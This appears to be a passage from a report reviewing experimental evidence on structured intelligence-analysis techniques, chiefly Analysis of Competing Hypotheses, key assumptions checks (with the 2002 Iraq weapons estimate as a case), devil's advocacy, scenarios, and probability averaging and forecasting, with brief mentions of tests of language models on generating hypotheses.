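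The base-rate result is the most worrying for anyone estimating threats. Half of the untrained analysts used the sizes of the tribes, but almost none of the ACH users did. Analysts can use base rates within ACH, but its steps direct attention to the evidence, and people following a procedure tend to stick to its steps.

An obvious objection is that analysts working on real intelligence problems rarely get exact percentages, a complete set of hypotheses and an informant who cannot lie. Dhami and colleagues reply that a method that fails on a tidy problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. Their reply is persuasive about the arithmetic but weaker about the rest of the method, because the tidy problem leaves out the tasks for which Heuer mainly recommended ACH, such as thinking of an explanation that nobody had considered or spotting that a source might be lying. Precise numbers also put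 ACH at a disadvantage, since its coarse scale discards their precision.

### Rumours, suspects and informants

Later experiments have used different participants and problems, but ACH has not done better. In 2019, Martha Whitesmith tested it on an intelligence scenario. It did not reduce confirmation bias or serial-position effects, in which people weigh evidence differently depending on where it comes in the sequence. In a note, Whitesmith lists a dozen published studies of such biases with fewer than 50 participants and argues that a small sample does not necessarily lack statistical power. That is true if the effect is large, but failing to find a modest effect in a small sample is not much evidence against it.

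Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin ran an experiment in 2020 in which volunteers playing analysts estimated the probabilities of three hypotheses, then used ACH and estimated them again. Their second estimates followed the rules of probability less closely than their first, and were no more accurate than a control group's. The volunteers' averaged estimates were also more accurate before they used ACH than after, and the difference grew as the researchers averaged more people's estimates.

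The same experiment tested double counting. Two of the clues were perfectly correlated, like a newspaper report and its copy. ACH users tended to rate both as separate pieces of evidence. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency, perhaps because the volunteers noticed that the two rows looked alike and copied their ratings from one to the other.

Karvetski and Mandel then tried to answer the complaint about tidy problems. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to judge whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case had a background check, which called one answer "likely" or "highly likely", and two informants. The informants had ratings in the codes that NATO countries use to grade sources. A1 means a completely reliable source with completely credible information, while F3 means nobody can judge the source's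 reliability and the information is possibly true.

Such cases have no correct answer, so the researchers measured coherence. Before seeing any case, participants gave their own numerical value for each phrase and code, such as the probability that an A1 informant was right. The researchers could then calculate what Bayes' rule implied for each person in each case. Every case also had a twin with the roles of gang member and street artist swapped. Someone who gave 70% to "gang member" in one case should give 70% to "street artist" in its twin.

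About half the participants used a version of ACH that copied a well-known software tool. It scored each rating according to how reliable and relevant they had judged the evidence to be, and they added up the scores. They did no better than the other participants on any measure. Their answers to twin cases differed by 22 percentage points on average, against 18 for the control group. The difference is small and just short of statistical significance, but it is the opposite of what advocates would expect, since they recommend ACH partly to make reasoning more consistent.

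In the same study, an item that ACH users themselves regarded as no better than a coin toss still moved the matrix about a third as much as an item they considered certain. If an informant of unknown reliability says that the suspect is a gang member, people mark the claim as consistent with that hypothesis because it mentions gang members. An analyst who enters an anonymous post about a Chinese laboratory's secret stock of chips runs the same risk of giving a rumour weight it does not deserve.

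Both groups were also too cautious, keeping their estimates too close to 50%. After the researchers adjusted for probabilities that added up to more than 100%, participants' estimates were about 13 points from 50% on average, when their own reading of the evidence justified 33 points. ACH did not correct this caution, which leads people to understate a danger when the evidence for it is strong. One weakness of the experiment is that the ACH group learned the method from a single slide and instructions along the way, which is much less training than an analyst gets.

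In the same year, Maegherman and colleagues tested ACH in a legal setting. They had 191 law students read about a suspect who might be guilty and then choose which further evidence to collect. Some students learned ACH, and the others received information about cognitive bias. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect, gave the exonerating evidence more weight, and lowered their estimates of guilt by similar amounts. So the students did not need ACH to look for disconfirming evidence, although the control group's short lesson on bias may have had some of the same effect. Only about a third of the ACH group reported using the matrix. On average they rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100.

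In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) tested parts of the ACH matrix rather than ACH as a whole. In their first study, 161 people at a British university, mostly students, judged two hypotheses using 12 items of evidence that the researchers had already rated. Some saw the usual ACH layout, with hypotheses across the top. Others saw a table with a row for each hypothesis, and the rest read a paragraph about each one. The researchers chose the evidence so that people who counted only supporting items would pick one hypothesis, while those who also considered contradictory items would pick the other.

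Overall, 57% of participants chose the answer that follows from counting only supporting evidence. The group shown a table with a row for each hypothesis was the only one in which most people chose the other answer. The standard ACH layout, with a column for each hypothesis, did no better than plain paragraphs. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to read along a row than down a column, and to consider one hypothesis at a time. If the result holds, agencies could rotate the table at no cost. But the result comes from one experiment with students, which could not distinguish people who balanced both kinds of evidence from people who looked only at contradictions.

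In the second study, 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets, none of them trained in ACH, worked through four similar problems. Of these, 66% balanced the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, which is the habit ACH is meant to correct, and 15% relied only on contradictory evidence, as ACH recommends. Nearly all the analysts who balanced the evidence changed their answer when the researchers changed the credibility of the sources, but only a third of those who relied on contradictory evidence did. That group had only nine people, so the one-third figure is weak evidence. The 66% figure is firmer, and it suggests that confirmation bias is a smaller problem among trainee analysts than advocates of ACH assume.

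A reader who annotated a critique of ACH on Hypothes.is offers an explanation more favorable to the technique: Heuer's work may already have reduced confirmation bias among analysts, leaving little effect for an experiment to detect. Analysts may have picked up his advice from colleagues without formal training. Of the 25 British analysts in the control group, 14 drew up a matrix with hypotheses across the top before anyone had taught them ACH. But nobody measured analysts' bias before Heuer's methods spread, so there is no way to check. Even if the explanation is right, it gives agencies little reason to keep devoting training time to ACH.

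### Two reviews with opposite verdicts

Two reviews of this literature reach very different conclusions about ACH. In the dissertation *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, Stephen Coulthart rated the evidence for 12 techniques and found moderate to strong support for three, including ACH. In a 2017 article on the same work, Coulthart wrote that ACH was effective and had a highly credible evidence base. *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (Wilcox and Mandel, 2024) found that ACH had little or no overall benefit to judgment and some possibility of harm. Wilcox and Mandel advise intelligence agencies not to require analysts to learn or use it.

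Much of the difference comes from when the reviews were published. Coulthart's came out before the trial of British analysts, when the only experiments were Folker's, Lehner's and a few small ones with students or engineers. Wilcox and Mandel count seven articles describing six experiments, which appear to be Lehner's study, the British trial (reported in two papers), Whitesmith's study, two 2020 studies by Karvetski and colleagues, and one with law students. All but Lehner's came out after Coulthart's review.

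The reviewers also seem to have asked different questions. Coulthart drew on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, far more research than the few direct trials, and a technique can do well in such a review because research supports its parts. Wilcox and Mandel asked whether the whole procedure improves judgment. They accept that parts of it might help, which fits the British finding about rating evidence.

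Coulthart's results don't support ACH as firmly as the verdict suggests. The review concluded that weighing evidence seems to matter more than looking for disconfirming evidence, and an experiment with 21 graduate students also suggested this. But looking for disconfirming evidence is the distinctive part of ACH, and its tally weighs evidence crudely. Coulthart's findings are therefore compatible with replacing the scoring rule.

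Wilcox and Mandel have the better case because they had better experiments to draw on. However, Mandel helped run three of the six, so he was judging his own work, and a problem with his team's approach, such as its reliance on invented cases with numerical answers, would affect half of the evidence. The other three experiments came from separate teams, and none showed a general benefit either. Lehner's experiment found a gain only among people with no experience of analysis, who are not the people agencies employ.

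### What nobody has tested

The experiments are good evidence against a large benefit from ACH, but they could have missed a small benefit or a small harm. With 25 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the method shifts the average by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, which psychologists regard as large. With the 227 people in the graffiti study, the figure is a little under 0.4. The British result also comes from a single problem with a single correct answer, and ACH might have done better on another problem, such as one with equal base rates.

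Most participants were students, members of the public or analysts near the start of their careers. Testing experienced analysts would make the results more relevant, but it probably wouldn't show that ACH works, since Lehner's experienced participants gained nothing from it. Karvetski and Mandel suspect that ACH harms the best analysts most, by diverting their attention from the subject to the procedure, and that it might help the weakest. They have not tested this idea. If they are right, agencies should reserve ACH for beginners, who are roughly the people they teach it to now, and stop urging experts to use it.

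The largest gap in the research concerns the benefits that Heuer stressed most. In all the experiments on accuracy and coherence whose design is clear, the researchers supplied the hypotheses. These experiments therefore can't test Heuer's main claim about the Indian nuclear tests, which was that ACH would have prompted analysts to add a hypothesis. Nor has anyone compared teams using ACH with teams working without it, though Heuer's users valued it mainly for sorting out disagreements. Experiments on both questions would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give teams the evidence that analysts had before some past surprise and count how many listed the explanation that turned out to be true.

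No trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested ACH by itself, with people or with AI. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Before the Action*, which tested the generation of hypotheses. They collected 988 cases from research papers, company accounts, reports on computer failures and accident investigations, removed the conclusions, and asked 15 large language models to propose explanations worth investigating. Another model compared the answers in pairs, and its rankings agreed closely with those of human experts on 1,500 comparisons.

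Each model did the task twice, once directly and once with a library of 12 structured techniques it could choose from. The library included ACH, brainstorming and chronologies, all adapted from a textbook by Pherson and Heuer. The techniques raised one model's rating by 88 points and lowered another's by almost 60, while the best and worst models were more than 360 points apart. Across all 15 models, there was almost no relation between a model's strength and what it gained. The extremes resembled the pattern Karvetski and Mandel predicted for people, with the weakest model, Kimi K2.5, gaining the most and one of the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, losing the most. The researchers noticed that the techniques sometimes shortened the list of candidate explanations, the opposite of what ACH is for. Because each model picked its own mixture of techniques, the results can't show what ACH contributed.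 The ratings also measure how good the hypotheses looked to a judge, not whether they were true.

Language models might suit some parts of ACH better than others. The University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026) describes research that scored Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot against the US agencies' own standards for analysis. The models earned some of their highest marks for analysing alternatives. They struggled to describe the quality of sources, to express uncertainty and to separate facts from assumptions and judgments. On that evidence, a model could draft a sensible set of hypotheses for the matrix's columns, but an analyst would need to check every row of evidence.

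A model may also find telling evidence and fail to use it. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026), AI agents ran experiments to diagnose problems. In 91% of the sessions on one set of problems, the agent found a result that separated the competing explanations before it committed to an answer, but only 30% of the diagnoses in those sessions were correct. Similarly, the British analysts who used ACH could tell which facts were informative, but this did not improve their probability estimates. Laying out the evidence in a matrix did not solve this problem for them, so it is unlikely to solve it for a model.

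## Key assumptions checks, devil's advocacy and scenarios

An analyst can rate every item in an ACH matrix sensibly and still reach the wrong answer if all the ratings depend on a mistaken premise that nobody wrote down. In his foreword to Heuer's book, Douglas MacEachin, a former head of analysis at the CIA, described experts who start from plausible premises, reason correctly, agree almost unanimously, and turn out to be "dead wrong". He suggested that often one premise was mistaken, and that the experts had taken it from their own model of the situation instead of from evidence, even though they already had information that should have made them question it.

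### The key assumptions check

The key assumptions check targets this error most directly. The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* divides it into four steps, which the online guide *Key Assumptions Check* summarises. First, the group writes its current judgment where everyone can see it. Second, it lists every premise, stated or unstated, that must be true for the judgment to hold. Third, it asks why each premise must be true and whether it would stay true in all conditions. Fourth, it keeps only the premises the judgment needs and names the conditions or new information that would undermine each one. A check is most useful at the start of a project, but the guide also recommends one when a group has worked on an issue so long that its members may have stopped questioning their view.

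IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check* describes a version from a 2015 book by Beebe and Pherson, in which the group sorts its premises into supported, uncertain and unsupported. The group also brings in outsiders, because people who share a premise rarely notice it. Dstl's *Key Assumption Check*, from Britain's defence research laboratory, adds the question of whether a premise could have been true in the past but be less so now. That question is especially important for estimates of foreign AI, because a premise such as "this laboratory publishes its best model" can become false within months.

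Judging which assumptions are safe is hard. Pherson Associates (2010), a training firm, used the Washington-area sniper attacks of October 2002 as an example. Police were looking for a white man acting alone. The firm's slides gave figures for each part of that profile: 80% of serial killers are white, 99% are male and 99.9% act alone. If those traits are independent, a group that treats all three premises as safe has only a 79% chance of being right. The snipers were a man and a teenage boy, both black, so even the premise with the 99.9% figure was false. Using the figures also required assuming that the shootings were the work of a typical serial killer, although the slides' matrix included terrorism among its hypotheses.

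Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of the key assumptions check. Artner and colleagues count it among the four most common structured techniques, but none of the earlier experiments they list tested it. The case for it rests on face validity and on failures it might have prevented, most famously the American estimate of Iraq's weapons.

### Would a check have caught the Iraq error?

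The October 2002 US intelligence estimate of Iraq's weapons was wrong about nearly everything except missiles. It said with "moderate confidence" that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. President Bush appointed a commission to explain the failure, and *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of its 2005 report, traces the error to a premise that began as a reasonable guess.

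Iraq had used chemical weapons, concealed weapons programmes from inspectors and never accounted for some of its old stockpiles. Lacking good new information, analysts supposed that it probably still had hidden weapons, which the commission thought reasonable. But over time the guess "hardened into a presumption", and analysts began to demand evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. Some read contrary reports as further signs of concealment.

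Their main evidence for a nuclear programme was Iraq's purchase of high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies concluded that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, because the tubes could work in centrifuges and Iraq was good at hiding such work. But the tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. Investigators concluded after the war that rockets were the best explanation.

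A key assumptions check on the estimate might have produced something like the table below. The sorting is illustrative and was done with hindsight.

| Premise | What analysts had | Sorting | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had resumed nuclear work | A large programme before 1991, but mostly old information since | Uncertain | Signs that the old enrichment teams had broken up |
| The tubes were for centrifuges | They could work in centrifuges but suited rockets better | Unsupported | Deliveries to a rocket factory |
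| Iraq had mobile biological laboratories | Almost all the reports came from one informant, code-named Curveball | Unsupported | Proof that he was lying, as he was |
| Iraq obstructed inspectors because it had weapons | Its record of deception | Uncertain | Another motive, such as bluffing a hostile neighbour |
| Evidence was missing because Iraq hid it well | Its successful concealment before 1991 | Uncertain | Nothing that analysts could have named |

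In 2002 most offices would probably have rated these premises more generously. Iraq's history did support the first and the last two, and analysts who believed Curveball would have counted his reports as support too. The column for signs that would overturn each premise is harder to fill in carelessly. A group that honestly tried to complete it for the last premise would have had to leave that cell blank, which is a good reason to be less confident.

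*Issues for the US Intelligence Community* (Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues, 2005) gives reasons to doubt that anyone would have acted on the blank. Kerr, Wolfe and colleagues were former senior intelligence officers whom the CIA's director had asked to review the agencies' work on Iraq. They found that many papers had properly warned about the lack of direct evidence, and that some had acknowledged gaps. But no paper questioned the basic assumptions, and heavily qualified judgments soon became accepted fact. At about the time of the estimate, a CIA centre published a detailed list of what it still needed to know about Iraq's weapons programmes. The gaps on the list raised no doubts about whether the programmes existed, and collectors looked for more details about them when they could have been testing that premise.

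The agencies already had formal procedures for challenging assumptions in 2002 but did not use them. A rule like Section 603's would at least have required analysts to write their premises down, though listing assumptions is easier than challenging them. Artner and colleagues read papers by the National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, and found that many opened with a list of key assumptions but offered no alternative hypotheses. One memo relied on a crucial assumption that they thought open to challenge. The bill's exemption for the President's Daily Brief is a weakness, since the commission found serious flaws in the brief. Its short articles and eye-catching headlines left little room for doubt, and a run of items on one subject seemed to confirm each other even when they all came from the same source.

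A check done as a formality would only have listed the premise. A serious one would probably have made the estimate less confident without reversing it. The commission thought roughly the same was possible, writing that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know. That would have required doubts about a premise to change either the stated confidence or the orders given to collectors. Checking premises would not have exposed Curveball either, unless it had led someone to vet him.

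The same method could have helped with the opposite mistake twelve years earlier. In November 1990 analysts judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated programme. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer than almost anyone expected. They had assumed that they would see a programme if there was one. When this proved false, they drifted towards the equally untested assumption that a programme they couldn't see was probably there.

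### Devil's advocacy

A devil's advocate starts with the weakest-looking assumptions behind the accepted judgment, searches the evidence for gaps or deception, and makes the best case for another conclusion. The method is mainly meant to counter groupthink, and it gained official support because of the Iraq intelligence failure. In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee published its criticism of the prewar estimates, and John McLaughlin, the CIA deputy director who was about to become acting director, said the agency would add devil's advocate reviews to all future national intelligence estimates (Toledo Blade, 2004).

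Much of the research on group decisions favours devil's advocacy. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision* summarises earlier studies in which groups using devil's advocacy did better than groups that relied on an expert's advice without any built-in conflict. So did groups using dialectical inquiry, in which two sides argue for opposing plans. In Stone, Sivitanides and Magro's *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, 25 groups worked on a complicated planning task. Those using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, but took longer. Every group used one method or the other, so the experiment can't show whether either improves on ordinary discussion. Coulthart's review also rated devil's advocacy favourably.

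Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, tested whether it matters that a devil's advocate is only playing a part. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes Nemeth's account of one such experiment. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case, and each saw arguments that the researchers had written in advance but attributed to other group members. Two of these supposed members favoured low compensation, as the participant did. In some groups, another argued for a high award. Some participants believed this was the person's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers classified them.

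Genuine dissent led people to think more widely, while the devil's advocate mostly led them to think of further reasons for the view they already held. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, followed this up by measuring the number and quality of the solutions people proposed. Some groups knew that the advocate believed the assigned argument, some knew that the advocate didn't, and the rest didn't know the advocate's opinion. A genuine dissenter produced better results than the advocate did in any of these conditions.

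The first of those conditions is the most interesting for an agency. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, recommends the usual remedy of finding people who really disagree, for instance by giving roles to experts with different knowledge. That seems sensible, but an advocate whom the group knew to be sincere still did worse than a dissenter without an assigned role. A manager who finds a real sceptic and then appoints that person devil's advocate may therefore lose much of the benefit.

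The favourable studies and Nemeth's experiments can both be right, because an assigned critic may be better than no critic but worse than a real dissenter. The finding that role-played dissent hardens opinion is more troubling, because it suggests that a group could finish the exercise more confident and no better informed. However, it rests on what people wrote after a short discussion of a legal case, and nobody has shown that it holds for analysts who will have to defend an estimate for months. Artner and colleagues also warn that devil's advocacy can heighten confidence in a preferred hypothesis, but they rely partly on the same 2001 paper, so this is not a separate finding.

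Genuine dissent is no guarantee either. Specialists in the Energy Department, who knew more about centrifuges than anyone else in the government, doubted in 2002 that the tubes were for enriching uranium, and the State Department's intelligence bureau put its disagreement in the estimate itself. The majority kept its view. (The rival-teams version of the method, known as Team A/Team B, has a troubled history of its own in estimates of Soviet power.)

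### Brainstorming and the premortem

Brainstorming is meant to stop a group from settling on the first idea that seems good enough. Participants produce as many ideas as they can without criticising them, then sort them into clusters and look for anything surprising. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised the method in the 1950s, claimed that people think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

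Experiments have mostly found that people produce more ideas when they work separately and pool their lists, with duplicates removed, than when the same number of people brainstorm as a group. Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe (1987), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, found that the main cause was that only one member of a group can talk at a time. When they made people in separate rooms wait for their turn to speak, those people also produced fewer ideas.

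An easy remedy is for members to write their ideas down in silence first, then read and build on each other's, since seeing other people's ideas can prompt new ones. The version that American agencies teach already has participants write on sticky notes, which removes much of the waiting. However, the experiments mostly measure how many ideas people produce, while an analyst needs the list to include the true explanation, which a longer list makes more likely but doesn't ensure.

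In a premortem, a group about to finish a judgment imagines a future in which it has proved badly wrong. Each member privately writes an explanation of how that happened, and the group then compares them. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method for testing plans. Members can voice doubts freely because finding fault is the task, and writing privately means that no one has to wait for a turn to speak. In a 2010 experiment by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, people who did a premortem lost more confidence in a plan than people who criticised it in more familiar ways. That helps if they began overconfident, but the experiment did not measure whether their judgments became more accurate.

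### Scenarios

Scenario exercises, which the CIA's guide calls alternative futures analysis, are for questions that depend on too many factors for a single forecast. The group chooses a question and lists the forces that could shape the answer. The two most important and uncertain forces become the axes of a two-by-two grid. For the future of Chinese AI, these might be the supply of advanced chips and how closely the state directs the laboratories. For each of the four boxes, the group writes a story of how events could lead there and lists signs to watch for. The method is meant to counter the assumption that the future will resemble the present, which can lead analysts to underestimate or overestimate a rival.

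In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes two experiments in which working through scenarios made experts' forecasts less accurate. After imagining in detail how various futures could come about, the experts judged many of them more likely, and their probabilities added up to more than 100%. The British analysts who judged the captive's tribe made a similar error without using scenarios. In an estimate of a foreign threat, a well-written story about an AI-assisted attack could make the attack seem more probable without adding any evidence.

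Heuer and Pherson reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to show officials several futures they may have to deal with, not to predict. This is a fair description of the purpose, and an unlikely scenario can still be useful if it leads a government to prepare. But officials have to decide how much to spend on each possibility, and they will form some idea of the odds whether or not the paper gives any. Artner and colleagues report that some analysts believe attaching probabilities draws attention away from the less likely futures, while others think policymakers need them. When analysts do attach probabilities, Tetlock's result applies. The simplest protection is to estimate the probabilities separately from writing the scenarios and make sure they add up to 100%.

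### What RAND found in finished reports

Almost all the evidence so far comes from students or people working on invented problems. Artner and colleagues instead read real intelligence products to see whether analysts had used structured techniques and whether the techniques had improved the papers. Of the 63 papers they sampled, 18 showed some use of a technique.

| Papers | Number | Used a technique | Techniques |
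|---|---|---|---|
| CIA intelligence assessments from two weeks in July 2014 | 29 | 6 | Scenarios (3), key assumptions check (1), Team A/Team B (1), indicators (1) |
| National Intelligence Council products posted in July 2014 | 14 | 4 | Scenarios (2), "what if?" analysis (1), indicators (1) |
| Defense Intelligence Agency and CIA papers from 2013 on four issues | 20 | 8 | Scenarios (5), brainstorming (1), indicators (1), structured historical analogies (1) |

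The reviewers judged the papers against the standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203. Papers that used a structured technique considered a wider range of outcomes and were generally better at separating assumptions from judgments. The others tended to present one outcome and assume that current trends would continue. The two groups were otherwise fairly similar. Few papers in either group consistently described how reliable their sources were, and some scenario papers listed signs to watch for that were too vague to detect.

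In the paper built around a full key assumptions check, the analysts identified four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment. For each, they set out the evidence for and against it, the gaps in the information, and what would follow if it was wrong. They also looked for signs that it was no longer true. An appendix recorded how confident they were in each assumption, who disagreed, and how much the conclusion depended on it. The reviewers thought this effective, but better suited to specialists than to a senior official who wanted one most likely outcome.

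The review did not assess accuracy, so it can't show whether the techniques made analysts more accurate. Nobody could yet have judged the accuracy of most of the papers, because those that used techniques mainly concerned future developments. Analysts also chose whether to use a technique, so the difference may be due to more careful offices or more open-ended questions. The clearest advantage is also partly circular. The directive requires analysts to include alternatives, and a paper made of alternative scenarios will meet that standard whether or not the scenarios are any good.

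### Transparency and insight

Many practitioners would say that accuracy is the wrong test. Gustafson, in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, argues that the value of the techniques "lies in what they make visible". A commander who can see an estimate's assumptions and indicators, and the alternatives the analysts considered, can judge how far to trust it. Others value the techniques for helping analysts notice something new, but doubt that any procedure can replace expertise. Artner and colleagues liken intelligence, on this view, to football scouting, which helps a coach understand and counter the other team without having to predict who will win.

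This is a reasonable defence, but transparency helps only if readers use it. The judgments in the papers on Iraq became accepted facts despite their visible caveats. Artner and colleagues doubt that senior officials will often have the time or inclination to retrace the logic behind several opposing outcomes.

Researchers could test the claim by giving officials one of two versions of the same estimate, both containing the same weak premise. One version would sort its premises and tie them to warning signs, and the other would be in ordinary prose. If transparency works, readers of the first version should find the weak premise more often and rely less on the conclusion. Researchers could also record whether readers find it when they have only ten minutes to read.

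Insight is harder to measure, because an idea can look clever and be wrong. Artner and colleagues suggest choosing questions that analysts could not answer at the time but that later events settled, such as the properties of a secret weapon that a country then used in battle. Evaluators would check whether the techniques had pointed to the right answer when most people believed something else. An agency could test key assumptions checks in a similar way, by assigning them at random to some of its papers and waiting to see which premises failed. It would then count how often the papers in each group had named the failed premise beforehand, and how often the analysts had lowered their confidence because of it. Estimates of foreign AI would suit such a trial, because laboratories release new models every few months and many of the premises would soon fail.

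## Numerical probabilities, averaging and forecasting

Nobody can check a claim that a Chinese laboratory "may" overtake its American rivals, because any outcome would fit it. Most of the methods that have improved accuracy in tests therefore start by having analysts write down a probability. Others can then check it against the analyst's other probabilities, average it with colleagues' estimates, or score it after the event.

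### Repairing and averaging probabilities

In the trial of 50 British analysts, which found no gain in accuracy from ACH, the probabilities for the captive's four possible tribes added up to far more than 1. A computer program can correct this afterwards without any information about the subject. Suppose an analyst gives four hypotheses, exactly one of which is true, probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2. The program finds the set of probabilities that adds up to 1 with the smallest sum of squared changes. Here it subtracts 0.05 from each, giving 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25.

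The repair always reduces the analyst's squared error. All the sets of four numbers that add up to 1 form a flat surface, and the repair moves the analyst's numbers to the nearest point on it. This brings them closer to every other point on the surface, including the perfect forecast, which gives 1 to the true hypothesis and 0 to the rest. If the third hypothesis is true, the squared error in the example falls from 0.58 to 0.57. The gain is small because the probabilities added up to only 0.2 too much. For an analyst whose probabilities added up to 1.77, the average among the ACH users, the gain would be about 0.15.

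In the trial, repair cut the average error per tribe by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. Simply dividing each probability by the total did slightly better. But a person who ignored all the evidence and gave each tribe 25% would have had an error of about 0.14, so repair only brought the typical analyst to roughly that level. Repair also leaves the hypotheses in the same order, so it can't help an analyst who ranked the wrong one first.

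Averaging several analysts' forecasts can improve accuracy. The standard measure for a single forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose three analysts put the chance of an event at 20%, 30% and 55%, and it doesn't happen. Their scores average 0.14, while their average forecast of 35% scores 0.12. If the event does happen, the figures are 0.44 and 0.42. The improvement is the same in both cases because it depends only on how far apart the analysts' forecasts were.

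This explains an awkward result in the trial. Repairing the probabilities and then averaging all 50 analysts cut the error by 61%, to 0.09, but averaging random numbers cut their error by about as much, because the average of scattered guesses settles near the middle whether or not the guessers know anything. Averaging more random numbers never improved the ranking of the tribes, however, while the analysts' average ranking came steadily closer to the correct one as the researchers added more people. So the analysts did know something, and averaging brought it out. Averaging just three analysts achieved most of the reduction in error, so the method needs few people.

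Agencies rarely average separate estimates from their analysts. A draft usually goes to colleagues and a manager for comment instead. Averaging also can't remove an error that everyone shares, which is a serious limitation for threat estimates. Fifty American analysts who all presumed in 2002 that Iraq was hiding weapons would have produced a confident but wrong average.

### Teaching people to reason with probabilities

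Analysts can also learn to make fewer of these mistakes. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, tested a short tutorial with 43 trainees at Canada's school for military intelligence. It taught them to replace percentages with counts of cases, drawn as a tree. Mandel illustrates the problem with breast-cancer screening. Among women of 40 who attend, 1% have the disease. The test detects 80% of those cases, but it also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. In one survey, 95 of 100 doctors put the chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer at roughly ten times the right figure. The calculation is easier with counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, as do 95 of the 990 healthy women. The chance is therefore 8 in 103, or about 8%.

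The share of trainees who consistently chose the answer they had rated more probable rose from 53% before the tutorial to 83% after it. Their probabilities for a hypothesis and its opposite added up to 0.91 on average before the tutorial and 0.99 after it.

Mandel had no control group and tested people straight after the lesson, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The test problems also gave both answers equal base rates, so the study can't show whether the tutorial would correct the neglect of base rates seen among ACH users. In other experiments, people who learned with counts did as well five weeks or three months later as they had on the day of the lesson, while people who learned the formula for Bayes' rule forgot much of it.

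The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence agencies' research arm, has funded software meant to improve on existing structured techniques. One such tool, TRACE, lets people choose which reasoning aids to use and in what order. Its developers ran an online experiment comparing it with a technique that has a fixed sequence of steps and with unaided reasoning. They graded the TRACE users' reasoning as better than that of either other group, though good reasoning is not the same as accuracy. The participants were American graduates working on invented cases, and some people in the unaided group found a way to annotate the source documents, so they were not entirely unaided. The result suggests that a rigid order of steps may be part of the problem with the older techniques, but independent researchers need to repeat the experiment.

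IARPA's CREATE programme also funded BARD, software in which small groups map causes and effects and assign probabilities, and the computer applies Bayes' rule. In *Individuals vs. BARD*, groups using it did much better on invented probability problems than individuals working without it. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the software from the effect of working in a group, but BARD does handle the arithmetic that ACH's tally gets wrong.

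### Forecasting tournaments

IARPA's best-known experiment was a public forecasting tournament that began in 2011. Over four years, five university teams answered hundreds of questions, such as whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before 10 May 2014, according to *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, which draws lessons from the tournament for coaches. IARPA dropped the teams that missed its standards.

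The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers helped to lead. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The team gave more weight to forecasts from people with good records and had the top 2%, whom it called superforecasters, work together. It also randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course of about an hour, which improved their accuracy by roughly 10% over the following year.

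The team also pushed its averages towards 0% or 100%. If several people with different information each say 70%, the true chance is probably higher, because each of them lacks the evidence that persuaded the others. One common formula replaces a probability $p$ with

$$\frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}$$

where $a$ is greater than 1. With $a = 2$, 70% becomes 84%. The right value of $a$ has to come from past forecasts, and a group that is already overconfident will do worse if someone sharpens its numbers.

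Analysts inside the agencies could trade on a classified prediction market, where the price of a contract that pays out if an event happens serves as the event's probability. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared that market with ordinary intelligence reports. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports and posted the same questions on the market. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied, though not every analyst covered every question. The market's probabilities were closer to the truth by 0.114 on average.

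*Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (Mandel, 2019) reexamined the data and found a reason for doubt. The five readers had also given their own forecasts on the questions they covered before and after reading the report.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.188 |
| Reader's own forecast before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Reader's estimate of what the report implied | 0.252 |
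| The same estimate, updated with later news | 0.238 |
| Reader's own forecast after the report and later news | 0.150 |

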